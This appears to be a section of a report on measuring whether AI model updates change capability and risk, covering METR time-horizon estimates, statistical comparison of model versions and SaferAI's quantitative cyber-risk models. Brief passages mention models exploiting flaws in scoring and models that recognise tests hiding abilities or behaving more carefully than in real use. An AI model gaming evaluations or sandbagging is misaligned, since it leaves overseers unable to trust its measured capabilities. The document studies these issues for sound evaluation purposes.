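Resampling the attempts accounts for aleatory uncertainty, since the same model may pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. Resampling the tasks accounts for some of the epistemic uncertainty, which METR can reduce by adding tasks. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

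### Saturation

That gain did not last long. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the specific number literally because the tasks were nearly saturated. The interval's upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task, which is under 30 hours.

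*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that, to locate a model's limit, METR needs easy tasks that the model solves and hard ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its upper limit lies. Its success rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer (the slope, β, is about 0.6). If its success rate on 12-hour tasks had been 55% instead of 50%, the same slope would have put its time horizon at about 17 hours.

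Tests scored as a percentage saturate in a similar way. Suppose an improvement raises a model's odds of answering any question correctly by 65%. A model that scored 50% would now score about 62%, but one that scored 96% would reach only 97.5%. A developer would need roughly eight times as many questions to detect the second rise. Flawed questions and careless slips also make up a larger share of the few remaining failures, so the score may be a poor measure of the model's real limits.

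In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran into the same problem when it tried to measure a narrower ability, how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning. The model came close to saturating the tasks, and the estimate was eight minutes to an hour.

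A range or a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", is the right way to report a saturated test. If a developer finds no increase on such a test after an update, it has learned almost nothing about whether capability rose.

### How much the method matters

The bootstrap treats METR's formula and human times as fixed. In a sensitivity analysis, METR varied these and other choices to see how the figure for Opus 4.6 changed.

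| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out and human times corrected | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, oddly, a better record produces a lower time horizon. METR's formula treats success on very short tasks as almost certain, so a few careless failures on them make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted all the short tasks as solved, the curve steepened and the time horizon fell by a quarter.

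Leaving out the public tasks matters because a model may have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that accounted for the difference. Nearly all of this large difference came from a few tasks about machine learning research, and Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the data, measured how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise.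 It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction in the time horizon between zero and 60%.

Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

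Most of these results fall inside the published interval, though the one in the last row of the table is close to the lower end. METR's staff consider the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the method of analysis. For a single model, the interval is wide enough to include the results of most reasonable methods, but a developer that changes its method between two reports could produce a large rise or fall in the estimate even if the model stays the same.

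### Same models, different estimates

METR has made such changes twice in 2026. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This table shows its estimates, in minutes, for four models that had not changed.

| Model | Old tasks (interval) | New tasks (interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
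| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new estimate for this version of GPT-4 lies outside its old interval, but the other models' new estimates lie well inside theirs. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It also notes that its intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new sets overlap heavily. The estimates should therefore have moved less than the intervals suggest.

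In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. Its formula had included an extra term that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The effect on older models was smaller, so the correction also changed how fast AI seemed to be improving.

The January revision, by contrast, had made the pace look faster. Estimates for old models mostly fell and those for new ones rose, so the time horizon of the leading models since 2023 now appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 6.9 at the new rate and about 4.6 at the old one. The pace is less sensitive to errors in human times, since ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

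Percentage changes in the time horizon are hard to compare. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard the tasks were for AI. Raising the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between two and 30 minutes, a small change in success rates can move the time horizon a long way, which may help explain why GPT-4's figure fell by more than half. A trigger defined as "a doubling of the time horizon" would be much easier to set off in that range than above it.

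### Re-scoring old versions

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's on METR's new tasks (320 against 214 minutes) and 2.1 times as long on the old tasks. A regulator who compared the latest figure for Opus 4.5 with the figure published when GPT-5 came out would get a ratio of 2.3. Neither model changed, so the difference between 1.5 and 2.3 would come from METR's new tasks and software and from chance.

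Evaluators can fix this by rescoring the old version whenever the test changes and comparing the two versions only on the same test. Anthropic did something similar, in words rather than scores, when it corrected its February rating in August.

Re-scoring older models on a new test takes planning. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its old list, because some of the others were no longer publicly available and some would have needed large changes to the scaffold. It did run the new tasks on two models before their developer withdrew them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping each retired version in working order, along with the tools, instructions and computing budget it was used with. If the old version is gone, the developer can at least run the new version on both the old and new tests, so that one model links the two scales.

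METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because its staff must look for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A developer that updates its system every three or four weeks would spend much of that time waiting for results. In the meantime, it can use shorter tests on questions that both the old and new versions answer, if it compares the results correctly.

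### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose an old version of a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and an updated version answers 73% of the same questions correctly. The updated version scores three points higher, but each score depends partly on chance and on which questions the developer chose.

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the developer repeated the exercise with new questions. For two versions tested on the same n questions, it is

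√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/n)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of results and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance of right-or-wrong answers is the share right multiplied by the share wrong, so here s₁² is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and s₂² is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197.

If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, ρ would be zero and the standard error would be about 2.9 points. But they are closely related and usually succeed and fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, because much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out.

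With that correlation, both versions would get about the same 317 questions right and the same 102 wrong. The old version alone would be right on 33, and the new one alone on 48. Only the 81 questions on which they differ provide evidence about which version is better.

METR used a paired comparison when it moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The intervals for o3 overlapped almost completely, at 49–171 minutes on the old software and 39–150 on the new. But the task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o had both done significantly better on the old software, so checking only whether two intervals overlap can miss a real difference.

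METR also calculates the interval for each model's time horizon separately. To compare two versions, an analyst could resample the same tasks for both, calculate the ratio of their time horizons in each resample, and report an interval for that ratio.

If the 500 questions came in 50 families of ten, and the differences within a family had a correlation of 0.2, the data would be equivalent to only about 180 independent questions. The standard error would rise from 1.8 to about 3 points.

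### How many questions are enough

Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. In the example, the three-point rise is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is not significant.

The model may still have changed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the data fit a rise of six points better than a fall of one. The test also has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If the true rise were three points, a test with 500 questions would detect it only about 38% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common standard, would take about 1,400 questions.

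A developer that reports "no significant difference" after a small test therefore gives a regulator little information. The rule also gives developers a reason to ask fewer questions, because with only 50, a rise of up to 11 points would not be significant.

### Showing that a difference is small

Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they state the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and the new drug passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

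The developer has to rule out an excessive rise for a dangerous capability, or an excessive fall for a safeguard, as in the drug trial. Suppose it sets a margin of five points for a dangerous capability. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rise to get an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the update passes if that limit is below the margin. If the observed rise is three points on 500 questions, the limit is 3 + 1.645 × 1.8, or about 6 points, so the update fails. With 1,400 questions the standard error falls to about 1.1 points and the limit to 4.8, so the same rise passes.

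Increasing the test from 500 to 1,400 questions makes the rise statistically significant and lets the developer show that it is below five points, whereas the smaller test could not show that the rise was small. The larger test is therefore more useful for deciding whether an update is a material change. The burden of proof also shifts to the developer, which now fails if it tests too little.

If the update made no real difference, about 420 questions would give an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. A two-point margin would take about 2,600 questions, so a test with few questions cannot support a narrow margin.

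The margin should be the largest rise that would not invalidate the earlier risk estimate or the decision based on it. Finding it requires converting test scores into expected harm, as the risk model in the next section tries to do. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it could choose one that the update happens to meet.

Shifting baselines are a problem here too. Ten updates that each raise the score by three points would take it from 50% to 80%, yet each could pass with a five-point margin. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the version in its last full risk report.

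### Errors outside the interval

All these calculations treat a model's performance on the test as its true ability. More questions make the estimate more precise but do not correct a mistake that affects every question. If a model could answer 80% of questions with good tools and prompts but answers only 70% with the developer's setup, a test with 10,000 questions would give an interval from about 69% to 71%, which excludes the 80% it could achieve.

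To limit under-elicitation, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and checks that the model has a large enough computing budget. The choice of scaffold can affect the estimate. When METR moved from its old software to Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon on the old set of tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR thought the old scaffold had probably brought out slightly more of the model's ability. The gap nearly disappeared on the larger set of tasks.

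Under-elicitation cancels out in a paired comparison only if it affects both versions equally. If a developer spent months tuning a scaffold for the old version and a day on the new one, the comparison would understate the rise in capability, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

Models that recognise tests can create a similar error, because they may hide an ability, or behave more carefully than they would in real use, on every question. If an update makes a model better at spotting tests, harmful behaviour may decline in the developer's results but continue in real use.

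The developer can still estimate these errors separately. For example, it could have a second team spend extra time on elicitation and report how much the score rises. Both errors usually hide dangerous ability, so it makes sense to add an allowance for them only to the upper limit. In the example with 1,400 questions, a one-point allowance for hidden ability in the new version would raise the upper limit from 4.8 to 5.8 points, and the update would fail.

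Test results can also overstate what a model does in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while real work depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier decisions. METR found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this gap. METR had estimated a time horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On METR's curve, such a model should complete well over half of all tasks that take people two to four hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks of that length, its agents succeeded an estimated 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. An analyst who uses a time horizon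 in a risk estimate has to allow for this gap separately, because the published interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts.

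## A quantitative model of cyber risk and its sensitivity to inputs

To tell whether three extra points on a test matter, a developer has to convert the score into expected harm. The most detailed public attempt to do this comes from SaferAI, a research organisation, which published two papers in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the general approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack and expresses the results in dollars of damage a year.

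### Splitting an attack into steps

Nobody can model every possible attack, so the researchers sorted attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how they work. They graded attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. This gave 560 possible combinations. They dropped those that were implausible, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI, and kept nine. These include phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states.

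In each scenario, yearly harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 categories, such as gaining initial access and spreading from one machine to others. They assume that an attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiply the probabilities of success at each step, each conditional on success at the previous one.

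Small gains at many steps therefore add up to a large one. An attacker with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. If an update raises the chance at every step to 85%, the attacker succeeds about 20% of the time, nearly twice as often.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. They used incident reports, police and industry data, and case studies, and an expert reviewed each of the nine baselines. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the supporting reasoning. The expert disputed all three, which is encouraging, though this was one trial with one person.

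### From test scores to probabilities

To estimate how AI changes these factors, the researchers used two tests, Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from bug bounty programmes). They ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and picked five of them. For each one, they asked experts how likely an attacker would be to get through a given step using an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The answers form a curve that maps test scores to probabilities.

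The curve is useful when systems change often because the experts do their work once, and a developer that tests a new version can then read a new estimate off the curve within days. But it only works while new versions still fail some of the tasks, and METR's time horizons have the same limitation. Leading models' Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than a year. Neither Cybench nor METR's test covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the researchers had to extrapolate from hacking tasks to phishing.

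The researchers gathered the estimates by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between these. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, which takes weeks or months. The researchers therefore did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

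The experts' ranges were hard to interpret. If experts judge their own uncertainty well, those whose best guess lies far from the group's average should give wider ranges. The correlation between this distance and the range's width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were confident in guesses that few colleagues shared. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently by overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

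For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

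Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the system that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as those it assesses. Replacing the estimating model between two reports can itself change the risk estimate, so a developer should first run the old and new estimators on the same version of its system.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a probability distribution for yearly harm. Using the same expert for all the factors in a run accounts for the possibility that someone who is pessimistic about one factor is also pessimistic about others.

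The computer draws values for each input from a full distribution. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If a successful attack costs at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million, the mean is $4 million, twice the most likely value.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm over the baseline, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by amateurs. A hypothetical system able to solve every task in both tests increased expected harm further. No single factor drove the rise in all scenarios. In most scenarios, uncertainty also grew with capability, which makes sense because experts have direct evidence about today's systems but must guess about future ones.

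In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers used current AI. The simulated experts argued that the tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the method, because the baselines often had wide ranges with a long upper tail, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges. This lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same. Comparing numbers from two different procedures can show a change that did not happen, as with METR's old and new tasks.

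Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions directly on their numbers until further work has validated them, because the use of simulated experts is still experimental. They think the models can already help with relative questions, such as which defences to prioritise. They also note that the nine scenarios cover only part of cyber risk, and that the models count only economic damage and keep defences fixed while attackers improve. *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), takes a wider view and says that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, although the costs may favour attackers.

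The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, because determined attackers can still get past most safeguards. To relax this assumption, the researchers suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains such access. This probability would matter a great deal when safeguards are updated. If a looser filter raised it from 10% to 15%, harm from that system would rise by half, even if capability test scores stayed the same.

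### Which inputs matter most

An invented example with three inputs shows how uncertainty passes through such a model. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year with the help of an AI system, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of $10 million a year. Experts are unsure of all three figures, so they describe each with a lognormal distribution whose median is the figure above. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.7 for attempts, 0.8 for the success rate and 1.2 for the loss per success.

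If the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up to 0.49 + 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.57, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm is √2.57, or about 1.60. Dividing and multiplying the $10 million median by exp(1.645 × 1.60) gives a 90% interval of about $0.7 million to $140 million. The expected harm is the mean, $10 million × exp(2.57/2), or about $36 million.

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the analyst moves each input in turn across its 90% range while holding the others at their medians.

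| Input | Median | 90% range | Harm as this input alone varies | Share of variance (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 32–316 | $3.2–32 million | 19% |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.5–7.5% | $2.7–37 million | 25% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $0.7–36 million | $1.4–72 million | 56% |

The loss per success matters most. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends the same kind of exercise to find which inputs push a risk past a limit, so that regulators can set intermediate limits on those inputs. The method is easy to explain, but it changes only one input at a time. No row of the table reaches $140 million, because harm that large usually requires several inputs to be high at once.

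Variance-based analysis, also called Sobol analysis after the mathematician who developed it, varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order share is

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

where E is an average and V a variance. The analyst fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of Xᵢ. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share that Xᵢ explains alone. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) notes that the shares divide up the variance in this way only if the inputs are independent.

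The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the logarithm of harm. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so each share is the variance of the input's logarithm divided by 2.57. For harm in dollars, the loss per success alone explains 27% of the variance, the success rate 7% and the number of attempts 5%. The remaining 61% comes from combinations, such as a high success rate together with a large loss.

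A second measure, the total-order share, also counts an input's combinations with other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input perfectly (*Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, 2022). For harm in dollars, the total-order shares are 83% for the loss, 51% for the success rate and 42% for attempts. They add up to more than 100% because each combination is counted once for every input in it. A developer should therefore state which scale and which share it uses, since "the loss explains 27%" and "the loss explains 83%" can both be true of the same model.

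Calculating both kinds of share for p inputs takes N × (p + 2) model runs, where N is the size of the random sample, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. A model that only multiplies numbers can finish these in seconds, so computing time is no reason to leave the analysis out.

Murray and colleagues used a related measure, which compares the whole distribution of harm with the distribution that remains after fixing one factor. Their four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, unlike the three in the invented example. Better data on any one of the four would therefore have left most of the uncertainty.

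### The effect of an update

Suppose the developer updates the system in the invented example. Tests and experts suggest that the update multiplies the success rate by about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithm. Median harm rises from $10 million to $15 million, and expected harm rises from $36 million to $55 million. The 90% interval was $0.7 million to $140 million before the update and is about $1 million to $214 million after it. These intervals overlap almost completely, so someone who saw only them might conclude that nobody can tell whether the update made a difference.

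But the uncertainty that makes the intervals so wide is the same before and after the update. If the average loss is $20 million rather than $5 million, it is $20 million for both versions. Dividing new harm by old harm cancels the number of attempts, the old success rate and the loss, leaving only the multiplier. The 90% interval for the ratio therefore runs from 1.5 ÷ exp(1.645 × 0.2) to 1.5 × exp(1.645 × 0.2), which is 1.08 to 2.08. The chance that the update increased harm is about 98%.

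If an analyst simulated the two versions separately, with fresh random draws for each, the ratio would instead seem to lie between 0.04 and 63, and the chance of an increase would seem to be only 57%. The remedy is to pair the versions, as one would when testing both on the same questions. Each round of the simulation should use the same draw of the shared inputs for both versions and record the ratio.

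The loss per success thus accounts for most of the uncertainty about the level of risk but none of the uncertainty about the ratio. It also affects the dollar increase in risk, which has an expected value of about $19 million but could be far smaller or larger. A regulator needs that figure too, because a 50% increase in a very small harm may not merit attention.

The cancellation also requires that the update not change the shared inputs. If the new version lets criminals attack larger companies, the average loss also changes, and the analyst has to estimate that change separately. Murray and colleagues looked for this effect by modelling the same attacks on small and large targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware. The results for infrastructure were mixed, since more attackers turned to large facilities but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

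Uncertainty about the change also accumulates over updates. Four updates like this one would multiply harm by about five, with a 90% interval of 2.6–9.8 if their errors are independent. If the developer makes the same error each time, for instance by under-eliciting every new version to the same degree relative to the one before, the interval widens to 1.4–19.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among its contributors, to explain where an increase comes from. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the sum of all factors' logarithms. If an update doubled the number of attackers and multiplied the success rate by 1.5, the attackers would account for ln 2/(ln 2 + ln 1.5), or 63% of the rise, and the success rate for 37%. These shares differ from variance shares, because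 a factor can explain the whole increase and still contribute little to the uncertainty about total harm.

### Correlated inputs

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought this was rarely justified. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection, so the success rates at those two steps tend to rise together.

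The distribution of harm has a longer tail when high values of the inputs tend to occur together. If the logarithms of attempts and success rate in the invented example had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of log harm would rise from 2.57 to 3.13. Expected harm would rise from $36 million to about $48 million, while the median would stay at $10 million. An analyst who assumed independence would understate expected harm by a quarter, even with the same best guess for each input.

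Estimating correlations takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Some workshop participants worried that explicit correlations would add as much uncertainty as they removed, because the correlations are themselves uncertain. This is one argument for small models. Another option is to add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps at once.

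The most important common cause may be under-elicitation, which makes every scenario understate the risk at the same time because all the estimates rely on test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that the probability of under-elicitation will influence the result more than any other input once analysts include it.

### Alternative structures

Changing a model's inputs cannot show whether its structure is wrong. The example assumes that criminals make 100 attempts a year regardless of their success rate, but a higher success rate could attract more criminals. If attempts rose in proportion to the success rate, the update would multiply harm by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is outside the interval of 1.08 to 2.08. If victims improved their defences enough to cancel half of the extra harm, the multiplier would be only 1.25. The interval was calculated correctly, but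 it covers only uncertainty about the inputs to the original model.

SaferAI's models omit the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. SaferAI uses such networks to link the steps of one attack, whereas this one is meant to map the wider system of attackers, capabilities and defences, and to estimate how likely a threat is to cross a limit. It can include defences directly, but its standard form cannot contain loops, so it would still be hard to use it to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

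The workshop participants largely agreed that the field should expect to use several models. If models with different structures give similar answers, we can be more confident in them, and if their answers differ, the difference points to the assumption that matters. Two models may also give very different figures for total damage and still both rank one safeguard as more effective than another.

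Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasters, who average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. This works because forecasters can check their predictions every day. AI risk models have no such record, so any weights would be guesses. A developer would do better to report all the results, here 1.25, 1.5 and 2.25, with the assumption behind each.

### Break-even values and the value of information

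A regulator often needs to know only whether a result is above or below a limit. Break-even analysis starts from the limit and finds the value of each input at which the decision would change. If the limit is $50 million of expected harm a year, the old version passes at $36 million and the updated version fails at $55 million.

The update would have passed if it had increased expected harm by less than 38% (50/36.1 is about 1.38), or if the median loss were $4.5 million instead of $5 million. The experts' range for the loss runs from $0.7 million to $36 million, so none of them could seriously defend $5 million over $4.5 million. The decision to reject the update therefore depends on a $0.5 million difference that the evidence cannot support.

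A limit on the increase in harm would give a firmer decision. If the regulator rejected any update that probably raised harm by more than 25%, it would reject this one, because the probability of such an increase is about 82% whatever the loss per success. The regulator would also need a limit on total harm, or a long series of small increases could pass. Nuclear regulators combine the two kinds of limit, as a later section explains.

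Some decision-makers prefer to know the chance of a very bad outcome. In the example, the probability that yearly harm exceeds $100 million rises from about 7.5% to 12%. SaferAI's researchers caution that their method is weak here because it relies on experts' estimates of averages and probably misses rare, extreme losses. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

Break-even analysis identifies the inputs that could change a decision, and the value of information measures how much it would help to learn more about them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this value as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. Under this definition, information that could not change what anyone does has no value, even if it reduces uncertainty.

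Suppose the update in the example would benefit its users by $20 million a year, and the regulator approves it if the benefits exceed the expected increase in harm. That increase is $19.2 million, so approval yields an expected gain of $0.8 million. If the regulator could first learn the true average loss per success, it would reject the update whenever the loss was above about $10.7 million. The expected gain would rise to about $9.3 million, so this knowledge would be worth about $8.4 million a year. Learning exactly how much the update raises the success rate would be worth about $4 million.

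Real studies are imperfect, so these figures are the most that anyone should pay for them. Under a rule based only on the percentage increase, learning about the loss would be worth nothing, and the whole budget should go to testing the two versions. The best evidence to collect therefore depends on the rule, so a regulator should choose the rule before asking for more tests.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* likewise recommends choosing evaluations by the value of the information they provide. The calculation is harder in practice because one test may bear on several risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single measure can capture how informative an evaluation is, and that people must still make value judgements when the evidence is incomplete. If two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome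 one is necessary.

### Assumptions and missing outcomes

A model with dozens of inputs relies on dozens of assumptions that can go out of date. Participants at the workshop suggested a register that lists the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Reports of new attacks, incident databases and records of how people use AI systems would then show which entries need review. In the example, a report that criminals now make 300 attempts a year would change one entry but not the other two.

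Such a register also lets an outsider check who supplied each number. The failures listed in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) include having the same experts supply and validate a model's inputs, and reporting probabilities without a sensitivity analysis of the least certain inputs.

It is much harder to check whether a model is right. Modelers can check flood models against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that concern AI developers have not happened. Even ordinary cybercrime is poorly recorded, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. As criminals adopt AI, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find, so assessors will have to guess at the baseline for marginal risk. Models of biological risk are harder still to check, because assessors have no database of attacks and must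 reason about events that have never occurred (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks on the model. If the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally consistent, although it can still be wrong. Researchers can also test single steps, for example by measuring how much better novices hack with an AI system than without one and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

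SaferAI's researchers propose recording their predictions before such trials take place. One of their ransomware models predicts that attackers who encrypt and steal data will attack much more often once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see such a rise. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, that is strong evidence against the model. Confirming a model is harder, because AI capabilities and criminal tactics change together, and a rise in attacks might have other causes.

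### Harms that nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that the analyst can write down the scenarios, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails for frontier AI. In medicine, regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to find it. With advanced AI, some harms have neither occurred nor been imagined, and we cannot assign a probability to an event we cannot describe. People also tend to expect the future to resemble the worst thing they have already seen.

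This objection applies to SaferAI's method in two ways. The method favours attacks that were common in the past, which its researchers defend by arguing that novel attacks probably make up a small part of risk over the next 12 months. It also omits the "leak" term, which Bayesian networks typically include to account for causes left out of the model. The experts at the workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe.

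As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would repeat the process to cover more events that no one had previously imagined. A US government programme on terrorism insurance already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and the wind speed. Detailed scenarios can also reduce exaggerated fears, because an implausible story tends to look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

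This process adds to the list of scenarios but does not complete it, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The missing scenarios matter more when a system is updated, because a new tool may open a kind of attack that no scenario includes. The ratio of new to old harm would then be 1.0 in every scenario, and the risk model would show no change. Before relying on the ratio, a developer should ask people who did not build the risk model what the update makes possible that was impossible before.

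Nobody can estimate the missing harm, but a break-even value shows how large it would have to be to change the decision. The old version in the example had an expected harm of $36 million a year against a limit of $50 million, so unlisted harms would have to add about $14 million a year to reverse its approval. A regulator who finds that amount plausible should demand a larger safety margin. Otherwise, the regulator can accept the estimate despite its gaps.

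## The EU code: when a Model Report must be updated

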